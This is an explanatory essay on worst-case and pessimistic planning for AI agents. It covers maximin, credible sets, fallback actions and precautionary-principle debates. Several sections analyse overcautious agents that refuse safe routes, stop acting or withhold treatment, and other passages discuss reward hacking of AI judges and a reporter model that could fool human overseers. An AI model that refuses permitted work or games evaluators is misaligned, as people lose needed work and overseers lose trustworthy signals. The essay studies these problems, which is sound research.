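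The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Taking the minimum therefore amounts to subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the mean. The penalty grows with the number of samples $N$, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 samples to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

For an action with a mean reward of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the expected minimum is about 0.4 with 10 samples, −2.5 with 100 and −4.7 with 1,000. The action has a 95 percent chance of beating a null action worth 0. It passes the worst-case test only if every sample is above 0, which happens 61 percent of the time with 10 samples and less than 1 percent of the time with 100.

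The number of samples matters less when the prior is bounded. If the weight of an unfamiliar terrain can lie anywhere from −20 to 20 with equal probability, the expected minimum is −16.4 with 10 samples and −19.6 with 100. Because even a small sample comes close to the lower bound, the agent's caution depends mostly on the range the designer chooses, whereas with a normal prior it depends mostly on the number of samples.

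The number of samples affects how cautious a planner is, even though it isn't labeled as a caution setting, so reports on a planner's behavior should include it alongside the settings that are. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) does so, comparing planners with 10 and 100 sampled lists of weights.

A more cautious setting sometimes helps. An and colleagues trained agents only on fixed records of past behaviour. Each agent used several networks to estimate an action's total future reward, and relied only on the lowest estimate. On two simulated locomotion tasks, the agents improved as the number of networks rose, and overtook the best earlier method by a wide margin. Unfamiliar actions were a real risk for these agents, which tended to overestimate the rewards of such actions and couldn't correct the estimates by trying them. Their uncertainty was about the consequences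 of actions, whereas a reward planner's is about what the designers want.

### The minimum at each step

The earlier two-square route showed that taking the minimum at each step makes a planner more cautious than taking it over a whole trajectory. The gap grows with the length of the route. If two cells score −5 and +5 under one hypothesis and the reverse under another, the whole-trajectory minimum is 0 and the per-step minimum is −10. With 20 such cells, the per-step minimum falls to −100 and the whole-trajectory minimum stays at 0, since a longer route doesn't have a lower total reward under either hypothesis.

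The −10 comes from a hypothesis that was never in the set, in which both cells are bad. Planning step by step is equivalent to adding every hypothesis that can be built by taking different cells' scores from different hypotheses in the set. With 10 sampled hypotheses and four kinds of terrain, there can be up to 10,000 combinations. Since adding hypotheses can never raise a worst-case score, the per-step planner is always at least as pessimistic about a route as the whole-trajectory planner.

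Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*. When a set of possible rewards is linked across states, the usual step-by-step planning method computes the value for the smallest set that contains it and lets each state's rewards vary independently. Gadot and colleagues warn that such a planner could keep a self-driving car from approaching its destination.

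They also compared the two approaches on a small problem in which the rewards of different states were correlated. They trained one policy against rewards that could vary independently in each state and another against rewards that shared a single limit on their total deviation, then tested both on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions. The policy with the shared limit was less pessimistic, but it had the better average over its worst 5 percent of results and was less sensitive to the size of the limit.

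Computing cost is the usual reason for planning step by step, but it is a weak one when only the rewards are uncertain. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that if the agent knows the effects of its actions and considers $K$ possible reward functions, the whole-trajectory problem is a linear program, a standard type of problem with efficient solvers:

$$\max_{\mu,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a) \quad \text{for } i=1,\dots,K$$

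Here $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and some policy must be able to produce these frequencies. The number $t$ is the worst-case return, and each reward function $r_i$ adds one constraint. The best policy may have to choose actions at random, as in the earlier coin toss between two routes, and it may depend on where the agent starts.

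Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the per-step version "substantially more robust" in a preliminary comparison of planning methods. They suspect this was because they drew a limited sample from the posterior. The per-step planner can use a different sampled list of weights to find the worst case for each kind of terrain, while the whole-trajectory planner needs a single list that gives every kind of terrain a low reward.

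Suppose a route crosses three kinds of unfamiliar ground and, under the posterior, each independently has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. With 10 samples, the chance that every kind is harmful in at least one sample is about 28 percent, but the chance that all three are harmful in the same sample is only about 1 percent. Without such a sample, a good score for one terrain can offset a bad score for another in the route's total.

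The per-step rule's invented combinations partly made up for hypotheses that the sample had missed, so the finding is evidence about small samples more than about the merits of the rule. If the researchers judged the planners by entries into lava, as they did in the main experiment, the comparison also ignored unnecessary detours. A designer has good reason to use the whole-trajectory minimum when it is possible to draw enough samples, but may prefer the per-step version when it is possible to draw only a few. The per-step version will probably reject some long but harmless routes.

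### When the sample misses the danger

A worst-case planner offers no protection against a hypothesis it never considers. In the road example, 10 samples miss h3, the hypothesis that the surface ruins the robot, 82 percent of the time, and 100 samples still miss it 13 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of including a hypothesis with probability $p$, an agent needs about $3/p$ independent samples, or about 3,000 for a one-in-a-thousand disaster. A sample that large will almost certainly include h4 as well. The rule ignores probabilities once the sample is drawn, so an agent that draws enough samples to include a rare disaster must also plan around trivial objections that are just as rare.

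Samples can also be too similar. An and colleagues found that one of their simulated tasks needed as many as 500 networks for stable learning, because the networks' estimates changed in nearly the same way when the action moved away from those in the data. In some directions, the estimates for unfamiliar actions were so close together that taking the minimum hardly penalised those actions. Training the networks to differ cut the number required to as little as a tenth.

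Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure this kind of overlap among AI judges that score answers. If $J$ judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

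Agreement among the judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if long answers were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check the scores against an outside standard, such as the known answer to a maths problem.

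Taking the lowest score doesn't solve this, since a shared error raises the lowest score along with the rest. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores found a correct answer for 10.8 percent of the problems, and choosing by the mean did so for 10.0 percent, a difference well within the noise. Only 3 percent of the attempts were correct, which left little room for any method to do better than the others.

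*Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined several real cases of language models exploiting the flaws of a reward model and found that ensembles did not prevent them. It also criticizes planning against the worst reward in a set calculated from the training data, because such a set reflects the limited number of human comparisons but not uncertainty about what the models learned in pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage of learning from general text. Ensemble members that share their pretraining can all inherit the same errors from it.

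More samples don't help if the true reward lies outside the class of hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. Probably no set of weights on three colours comes close to what Alice wants, so every hypothesis the robot can sample is wrong. A larger sample from that class could make the robot refuse more routes without preventing it from driving into the lava.

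## Choosing what the agent does when no action passes

A worst-case planner that only ranks its options can always choose one, because at least one option must have the highest worst-case score, however low. Other planners reject every action that falls below a minimum standard. Such a planner may reject all of its options, so its designers need to choose a fallback for when none passes. The agent could stay still, continue a familiar policy, hand control to a person, or take the least bad of the rejected actions.

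### When no action is verifiably safe

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes an agent that could run out of permitted actions. The agent makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates, and uses a world model to predict the effects of each action. For every action the agent might take, a filter estimates the long-run welfare that people could still reach if the best possible policy took over afterwards. It permits the action only if the estimate exceeds the designers' minimum by a safety margin.

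The margin allows for errors in the world model and for the limited number of simulated futures and people consulted. The part that covers the world model is

$$\frac{2\,\Delta U\,d'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\Delta U$ is the gap between the highest and lowest welfare a person can have at one step, $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and $d'$ is an upper bound on the model's error in the probability of any event. Suppose welfare at each step lies between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the designers require half of the greatest possible long-run welfare. Under the paper's formula, no action can then pass if $d'$ exceeds about 0.012, even with unlimited simulations. A model has an error of 0.012 if it gives a probability of 51.2 percent to an event whose true probability is 50 percent. The formula uses the model's largest error for any action in any state, so one badly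 modelled action can block all the others.

An action that fails this test may be harmless, because the model may be too inaccurate to show that it is safe. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor world model drastically reduces the number of verifiably safe actions, until the policy takes none and stops operating. At that point, they guarantee that society is probably not in a destructive state, meaning one from which even the best policy could not reach the required welfare. The guarantee covers only the present state, not what happens while nobody sets the tax rates.

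### What speaks for each fallback

Staying still is the simplest fallback. It needs no further predictions about unfamiliar actions, and people can usually restart an agent that has stopped. It suits machines that can stop without making their surroundings unsafe. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) contrasts a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern with a self-driving car that detects an unknown object in the road. If the vacuum stops, the floor stays dirty for a while. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but the paper recommends slowing down or safely changing lanes, both of which require the car to keep driving.

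Continuing a familiar policy keeps the work going in a way that people have already accepted. Designers can build this into the agent's planning by deliberately setting the zero point for scores at a human demonstrator's performance. The agent then scores each policy by how much better or worse it does than the demonstrator, whose own policy scores zero under every reward hypothesis.

Brown and colleagues tested this on a small grid of red and white squares whose penalties the agent did not know. The demonstrator had used only white squares, and the agent also had to plan from a corner where it had seen no demonstration. The researchers drew 2,000 reward hypotheses from the posterior and compared two planners, both of which scored plans by their average result over the worst 5 percent. The planner that measured its own total reward took a shortcut through a red square, because some hypotheses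 penalized white squares almost as heavily as red ones, which made a long detour over white risky too. The planner that measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's avoided red altogether. Heavy penalties on white squares would have lowered the demonstrator's reward as well, while entering a red square would lower only the agent's.

A familiar policy helps only in situations it covers, and the demonstrator had left no example of what to do in that corner. Copying the demonstrator too closely can also cause problems. An older worst-case method in the same test avoided red squares but also tried to match the demonstrator's totals for each colour exactly, and it moved so randomly that it did not always reach the exit quickly.

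The agent can hand control to a mentor, who may know what the designers want. *Safety cases for Pessimism* cites a proof that a pessimistic agent with a mentor performs at least as well as the mentor. But any handover takes time, so the agent also needs a fallback for the period before the mentor responds. For example, a car that is handing the wheel to its passenger still has to steer for the next few seconds.

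An agent that takes the least bad action treats inaction as one more option with its own downsides. It can always choose something, and its designers don't have to assume that waiting is safe. But the choice depends on comparing very bad scores, which usually describe situations nobody has observed. If one action's worst case is −900 and another's is −1,000, the difference may be an accident of how the designers wrote the hypotheses.

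### Is an idle agent a graceful failure?

Cohen thinks that an agent too pessimistic to be useful has failed gracefully. Designers who find their agent idle can give it more data or reduce its pessimism and try again, but they may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. This view also fits the dangers that *Safety cases for Pessimism* mainly discusses, which are lying and tampering with the feedback that the agent learns from, because an idle agent does neither.

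The claim is weaker where harm continues or begins when the agent stops. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway. Waiting on the entry ramp is mostly a nuisance to the drivers behind, but if the same car stops in a moving lane after merging, other vehicles may hit it.

A medical agent that withholds every treatment lets the illness run its course. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes the same problem in drug regulation, where it is called "drug lag". Long testing before a drug reaches the market protects people from harmful drugs, but it also keeps useful drugs from patients who need them. An agent that treated no one would cause no side effects, so it would have a perfect record if only the harm done by its actions were counted.

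Inaction can also stop being a safe fallback after deployment. The energy grid's coding agent, mentioned earlier, can safely do nothing while people still run the grid. If the utility later dismissed those people and relied on the agent, a refusal to act could leave faults unrepaired. Designers who choose inaction as the fallback therefore need to check that someone or something else can still do the work, and repeat the check as people come to depend on the agent.

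### A cautious planner that acts

In one of Brown and colleagues' experiments, the cautious planner was the one that acted. They modelled a factory machine that passes through four states as it ages. In each state, the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement is expensive, and its cost follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low average but a long tail of very high costs. The tail grows longer as the machine ages, because an old, unrepaired machine may suffer serious damage.

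The agent had no demonstrations to learn from. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 possible cost functions from these distributions and computed the best policy for different levels of caution. The risk-neutral policy, optimized only for average cost, never repaired the machine. The most cautious policy sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did so in the fourth. Policies in between repaired less often and gave up a little expected value for much better worst results.

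The most cautious policy here maximises the average result over the worst 1 percent of the sampled cost functions, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). A strict maximin policy would maximise the single lowest result instead, but it can favour repair for the same reason. In an invented example, replacement costs 10 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while doing nothing costs 5 on average but has a long tail (a gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and scale 10). The table gives the costs.

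| | Average cost | Average of the worst 1 percent | Typical highest cost in 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 42 | 64 |
| Replace parts | 10 | 13 | 13 |

An agent that looks only at the average does nothing, while one that looks at either of the other columns replaces the parts. The worst-case rule therefore favours inaction only when the designers have modelled it as safer than the alternatives, as they did for the delivery robot by giving inaction a score of 0 under every hypothesis.

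### When inaction is harmful and still wins

Giving inaction a realistic penalty does not always make the agent act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. People can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. Scientists disagree about whether the iron would save the lake, whether the lake will recover without it, and whether the lake will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the iron's side effects on animals that drink the water count as −5.

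| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, the agent does nothing, even though the model includes the death of the lake as a possible result. The choice is decided by the hypothesis that the lake will die anyway, in which case adding iron only adds side effects to the loss. Under minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one available under the same hypothesis, the agent adds the iron. If the lake is doomed, adding iron scores only 5 points less than doing nothing.

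Hansson defends maximin's choice as the precautionary one, since adding iron could lead to the worst outcome of all. The same reasoning is hard to accept in medicine. If a patient will die with or without treatment under one hypothesis, any drug with side effects has a lower worst-case score than no drug. A maximin agent would then refuse to treat the patient even if the drug would cure them under every other hypothesis. Designers should therefore look for hypotheses under which acting is futile as well as those under which it is dangerous.

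### Harsanyi's safe New Yorker

Arguments about maximin in ordinary life also depend on how people model inaction. Harsanyi's New Yorker must choose between a dull job at home and a good one that requires a flight to Chicago. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* extends the objection to daily life. A person who followed maximin could never cross a street (a car might hit them), drive over a bridge (it might collapse) or marry (the marriage might end in disaster).

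Harsanyi states in passing that he assumes the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon except in a plane crash. Without that assumption, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, so maximin favours neither. The example therefore shows maximin choosing badly, by favouring the dull job, only if staying at home is perfectly safe.

Harsanyi's main complaint, that maximin ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is, applies in both cases. He concedes that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he thinks this happens only when the option it picks has an expected value equal or close to the highest available.

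### Sunstein's objection: inaction fails too

Under the precautionary principle, governments should guard against possible harms before anyone has proved them. Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects to a strong form of the principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He accepts weaker forms, which only rule out using a lack of proof as an excuse to ignore a serious threat.

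Regulation carries risks too. If a country bans nuclear power, it may burn more coal. If strict limits on arsenic make the public water supply too expensive, people may dig private wells that contain even more arsenic. The strong principle therefore forbids these regulations as well as the risks they are meant to prevent. Sunstein concludes that it leads "in no direction at all", because it rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between.

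He also explains why people still think the principle tells them what to do. They notice losses from the status quo more than gains they have missed, and they tend to believe nature is benign. They therefore overlook the risks of leaving things alone, so the principle seems to favour inaction. A designer who scores the null action at zero without checking makes a similar mistake.

The argument is strongest against agents with a pass-or-fail standard, such as the filter for a government's decisions. If every action carries some possible harm and the standard tolerates none, no action passes, and inaction would fail too under an accurate model. A planner that ranks actions by their worst cases avoids this problem because it can still choose the action whose worst case is least bad. The ranking fails to guide its choice only when the worst cases are equally bad, as when every policy has the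 lowest possible value for Cohen and Hutter's agent.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply to Sunstein, whose argument assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that acting and not acting are usually about equally risky. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and past cases suggest that the two risks are often unequal. A rule with a threshold for serious harm therefore need not forbid everything. It would let the delivery robot take the road, where the worst outcome is a loss of 1 point, but it would not help the car stopped in traffic, which faces serious dangers whether it moves or stays.

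### Gardiner's conditions

In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) answers critics who call the precautionary principle vacuous, extreme or irrational. He limits the principle to cases that meet three conditions borrowed from Rawls. The people choosing must lack information about probabilities, or have good reason to doubt it. They must care little about what they could gain by taking the risk. And the options that maximin rejects must have outcomes they could not accept. A fuller version from 2006 adds that the outcomes must be realistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditions also require the cautious choice to guarantee an acceptable minimum.

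Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and the probabilities of abrupt changes are unknown. He cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 percent of world production. He also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent loss of 2 percent would delay a doubling of American income per person from 2060 to 2062. People who care little about that delay would have little interest in what they could gain by not stabilising emissions.

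The delivery robot's choice between the unfamiliar surface and the road meets the conditions for using maximin. The probability of ruin is a guess about untested ground, losing the robot may be unacceptable, and the designers may not care much about the extra 6 points for a quick delivery. Maximin is therefore a reasonable way to rule out the surface. The choice between the road and staying put does not meet the conditions, because the robot can lose at most 1 point, which is easy to accept, and the 4 points it could gain are the reason for having a delivery robot. The designers could use maximin for the first choice and expected value for the second.

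Stopping the car in a moving lane fails for another reason, which is that staying there does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. The conditions therefore don't justify using maximin to choose that option. The car's designers first need to provide a safer fallback, such as driving slowly to the roadside. Even then, maximin would be reasonable only if the other conditions held.

Deciding which outcomes are realistic is harder. Hopster, a philosopher, notes that several writers have proposed a filter for this, which one of them calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". It would exclude, for example, the idea that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. But the people applying the filter must decide which hypotheses are too far-fetched to count, even though they are assumed to lack trustworthy probabilities. Two designers with the same evidence could exclude different hypotheses and build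 agents that behave very differently.

Other philosophers question whether the conditions identify the right cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle does not capture people's intuitions about precaution, and that a collection of practices from navigation captures them better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to modify worst-case arguments so that they focus more on the worst outcomes without ignoring the others.

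The philosopher Greg Bognar objects that Gardiner's version of maximin is unnecessary. When nobody knows the probabilities, he suggests treating all the possibilities as equally probable and maximising expected value. He argues that this gives the same answers as Gardiner's version where Gardiner's conditions hold, and also works where they don't. Applied to the delivery robot's four hypotheses, Bognar's rule gives an expected value of 0 for staying, 2.75 for the road and −20.5 for the surface. The robot therefore takes the road, as the earlier analysis favoured, without estimating any probabilities.

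However, the result depends on how the designers count the hypotheses. Suppose they split h1, under which the surface is a harmless shortcut, into 17 versions with the same scores. The surface then has the higher expected value and the robot crosses it, even though nothing about the ground or the designers' wishes has changed. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because extra copies of a hypothesis don't change any worst-case score.

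## Leaving out improbable hypotheses

A one-in-a-million hypothesis can stop a strict maximin planner from acting. Designers can prevent this by dropping the least probable hypotheses before the agent looks for the worst case. They only have to choose a probability cut-off, and the posterior probabilities then determine which hypotheses are dropped, whereas the philosophers' filter for unrealistic outcomes requires someone to judge each possibility separately.

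### Cohen and Hutter's rule

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a posterior over world models, which it ranks at every step from most to least probable. It works down the ranking, adding up the probabilities, and stops as soon as the total exceeds a chosen share $\beta$. The models collected so far are the credible set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$, and the agent follows the policy

$$\pi^{\beta} = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

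Here $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent expects from policy $\pi$ if world model $\nu$ is correct, with later rewards counting for less. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ is "95% pessimistic". The ranking changes with each observation, so a model can drop out of the set and return later.

The same rule works for reward hypotheses. The delivery robot assigns a probability of 0.90 to h1, 0.07 to h2, 0.02 to h3 and 0.01 to h4. The table shows each option's lowest score at four settings.

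| $\beta$ | Hypotheses kept | Stay | Known road | New surface | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | h1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | New surface |
| 0.95 | h1, h2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | Known road |
| 0.98 | h1, h2, h3 | 0 | 4 | −100 | Known road |
| 0.995 | all four | 0 | −1 | −100 | Stay |

For any $\beta$ from 0.90 up to just below 0.99, the robot takes the road, which is the option the earlier analysis favoured. At $\beta = 0.99$, it stays put.

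That range exists only because h4, the trivial objection to the road, happens to be the least probable hypothesis. If h4 had a probability of 0.07 and h2 had 0.01, the robot would cross the surface for every $\beta$ below 0.97 and stay otherwise. It would never take the road, because the rule ranks hypotheses by probability and ignores how much is at stake under each one.

### How the designers divide the hypotheses

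Extra copies of a hypothesis affect a credible set, though not strict maximin. Suppose the designers split h1 into 100 equally probable versions that differ only in some detail irrelevant to the trip. Each version has a probability of 0.009, so h2, h3 and h4 now rank above all of them. With $\beta = 0.85$, the robot crossed the surface before the split. Now it stays where it is, because its credible set includes every hypothesis that counts against crossing.

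A similar problem arises when the hypotheses are lists of weights. Suppose the weight of an unfamiliar terrain has a normal posterior with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. If this is the only uncertain weight, the 90 percent credible set extends 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, to about 0.07, and the robot will cross the terrain. But suppose there are also nine independent uncertain weights for features irrelevant to the trip. The most probable 90 percent of the lists of all ten weights then includes some in which the terrain's weight is 4 standard deviations below its mean and the other nine are close to theirs. The terrain's lowest weight falls to about −7, and the robot will not cross it.

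A flat posterior causes a different difficulty, since no hypothesis is less probable than any other and the choice of which to leave out is arbitrary. If an unseen terrain's weight could lie anywhere from −20 to 20 with equal probability, a 95 percent credible set could leave out the lowest 5 percent of the range, the highest 5 percent or a slice in the middle. The worst-case weight is −18 if the set leaves out the lowest 5 percent and −20 otherwise. The posterior for lava is flat whenever the prior is flat.

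### The guarantee about unprecedented events

A high $\beta$ buys protection against harms that nobody described in advance. Take any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program can recognise within the model class's limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with at least the following probability, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time:

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

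The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, but it doesn't stop the mentor from causing $E$. The numerator, $1-\beta$, is the share of the posterior that the agent may leave out. In the denominator, $w(\mu)$ is the agent's prior probability for the true world model $\mu$. The vetoing model $\mu_E$ copies $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The factor $c_E$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$, so the whole denominator is the prior probability of $\mu_E$.

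Suppose $c_E$ is 0.001 and $w(\mu)$ is 0.1, so $\mu_E$ starts with a probability of one in ten thousand. For a 99 percent guarantee, the fraction in the formula must be at most 0.01, so $1-\beta$ can be at most one in a million, which means the agent must keep at least 99.9999 percent of its posterior.

In the proof, the share left out, $1-\beta$, has to be a hundred times smaller than the starting probability of $\mu_E$ so that $\mu_E$ is likely to stay in the credible set. The models outside the set have a combined probability below $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ must be in the set as long as its own probability is above $1-\beta$. Any policy that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent will choose a policy with a higher worst case or, if there is none, defer to the mentor. Misleading observations could still make the true model look improbable for a while. This would also lower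 the probability of $\mu_E$, because the two probabilities stay in a fixed ratio until $E$ happens. But by a standard result about fair bets, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts work with a higher probability for $\mu$. This helps a great deal if $w(\mu)$ is tiny. In the worked case, it could relax the requirement at most tenfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. This is because $w(\mu)$ can't exceed 1, and watching the mentor doesn't change $c_E$ unless the mentor causes $E$.

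### Strange disasters and strange vetoes

The setting in the worked case applies to every unprecedented event whose $c_E$ is at least 0.001. If the true model's probability never falls too far, the agent avoids all of these events, including a first ferry trip on a Tuesday if that is simple enough to describe.

An agent must be more conservative to guard against more complicated disasters. For a disaster that takes 30 extra bits to describe instead of 10, $1-\beta$ must be about one in a trillion. There are up to a million times as many 30-bit descriptions as 10-bit ones, and most of the events they describe are presumably harmless.

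An agent that refuses simple novelties will also keep meeting new ones as it gains experience. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the complexity of the simplest event still to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are missing from even enormous datasets.

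A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns one half. For any $\beta$ below 1, their agent eventually picks heads more than half the time. Both choices are familiar, so the agent can learn which is better without doing anything unprecedented.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a 99 percent pessimistic agent would outperform many human mentors. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that their observations make 99 percent certain. But with the figures in the worked case, a $\beta$ of 0.99 gives a bound of −99, which guarantees nothing. For an agent safe enough to have the guarantee, the relevant patterns are 99.9999 percent certain, and people probably miss far fewer of these.

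### Penalising complicated hypotheses

Designers can try to exclude strange vetoes by making complicated hypotheses less probable. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, the Adversary's search for a pessimistic world model can penalize complexity. If the penalty for adding a rule about ferries exceeds the permitted loss of fit, the Adversary can't use that rule. Designers can also look for training methods that make a particular kind of bad model more complicated, which would let them reduce the pessimism.

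The penalty depends on how the designers measure complexity. The usual measure is the length of the shortest program that computes the model, which varies with the programming language. A language in which the ferry rule is 10 bits shorter makes the veto about a thousand times more probable. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, say there are no clear criteria for choosing a language.

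Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad a choice of prior can be for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight and maximises expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior", which assigns most of the probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates.

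Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this environment has a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. Deviating is then worth at most 0.091, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 from it. Following the policy produces no evidence against the threat, so the threat remains as probable as before. The policy could be to do nothing. A credible set wouldn't help, because it includes the most probable model at every $\beta$.

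Leike and Hutter designed this prior to cause trouble, and a designer is unlikely to choose one so extreme by accident. But it shows that preferring simple programs isn't enough to rule out an absurd veto. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can ease the problem, for instance if the agent sometimes acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior. A cautious agent can't rely on this, because exploring means trying the actions that might be disastrous.

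### Being pessimistic about one question

*Safety cases for Pessimism* also proposes limiting pessimism to chosen questions. Given statements that people have labelled as true or as lies, an agent could be pessimistic about whether it is lying and risk-neutral about everything else. It would withhold a statement if any plausible model classified it as a lie, but the ferry hypothesis would affect its plans only in proportion to its probability.

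This suits the delivery robot. Suppose the designers tell it to be pessimistic only about whether an action would ruin it. It rules out the surface because of h3. It then compares the expected values of the other two options and chooses the road, at 3.95, over staying, at 0. It no longer rejects the road over the trivial objection in h4, even if h4 is more probable than h3.

The same idea could help people find out what an AI system knows. In a thought experiment by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, a system guards a diamond, and people train a second model, the reporter, to report whether the diamond is still there. The training could produce a reporter that passes on what the system knows, or one that predicts what a human watching on video would believe. Both fit the training data if the labels are correct, but a clever thief could fool the second. *Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests training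 many reporters and raising the alarm if any reports that the diamond is gone. This works if at least one reporter passes on what the system knows.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the questions. Alice never thought about lava, and she might not have thought to ask about ruin either. Broader questions, such as whether an action causes harm, cover more dangers but also bring back more of the strange objections.

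Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested a safety check of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their agent repeatedly chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no weights, which gave 1,024 possible theories. If a reward went above a set limit, an explosion ended the episode. The agent favoured actions with high expected reward, but the check blocked any action that looked too likely to cause an explosion under at least one theory in a credible set.

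The researchers built the set with a slightly different rule, which keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more theories and makes the check more cautious. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the check blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a simpler check that averaged the risk over the whole posterior, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse.

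Asking about only one kind of harm was therefore not enough to prevent overconservatism, even in a small game where the hypotheses always included the true theory. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

### A budget of uncertainty

Another way to limit pessimism is to restrict how many things can go wrong together. The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed this in 2004, in work on optimisation with uncertain data. They called the limit a budget of uncertainty. If part $i$ of a plan normally scores $v_i$ and could score up to $d_i$ less, the plan's worst case with a budget of $\Gamma$ is

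$$\sum_i v_i - \max_{|S|\le \Gamma}\ \sum_{i\in S} d_i$$

The set $S$ contains the parts that go wrong, and the maximum picks the $\Gamma$ parts with the largest possible losses.

Suppose a route crosses ten kinds of unfamiliar ground, each of which normally scores 2 but could score −3. If the robot plans for all ten being bad at once, the route's worst case is −30 and the robot stays at home. If it plans for at most three being bad, the worst case is 5 and it sets out. If each kind of ground independently has a 10 percent chance of being bad, the chance that more than three are bad is about 1.3 percent.

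*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) applies the idea to agents that make a series of decisions. Only a limited number of states can depart from their normal parameter values, but those that do can take any values in their permitted range. Grand-Clément describes how to plan for this by treating the problem as a game against an adversary. The planner makes a copy of the problem for each number of departures the adversary could have left. Each departure moves play to the next copy, and in the last copy the adversary must use the normal values. The planner can then work one step at a time without assuming the worst at every step, though the problem gets larger as more departures are allowed.

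A budget reduces the pessimism that comes from combining many bad values, which was the problem with taking the minimum separately at each step. It doesn't help when one bad value is enough to rule out an action. If the delivery robot treats h1 as normal and has a budget of one departure, the road can still score −1 and the surface −100, so the robot stays. With a budget of zero, it crosses the surface, and no budget makes it take the road.

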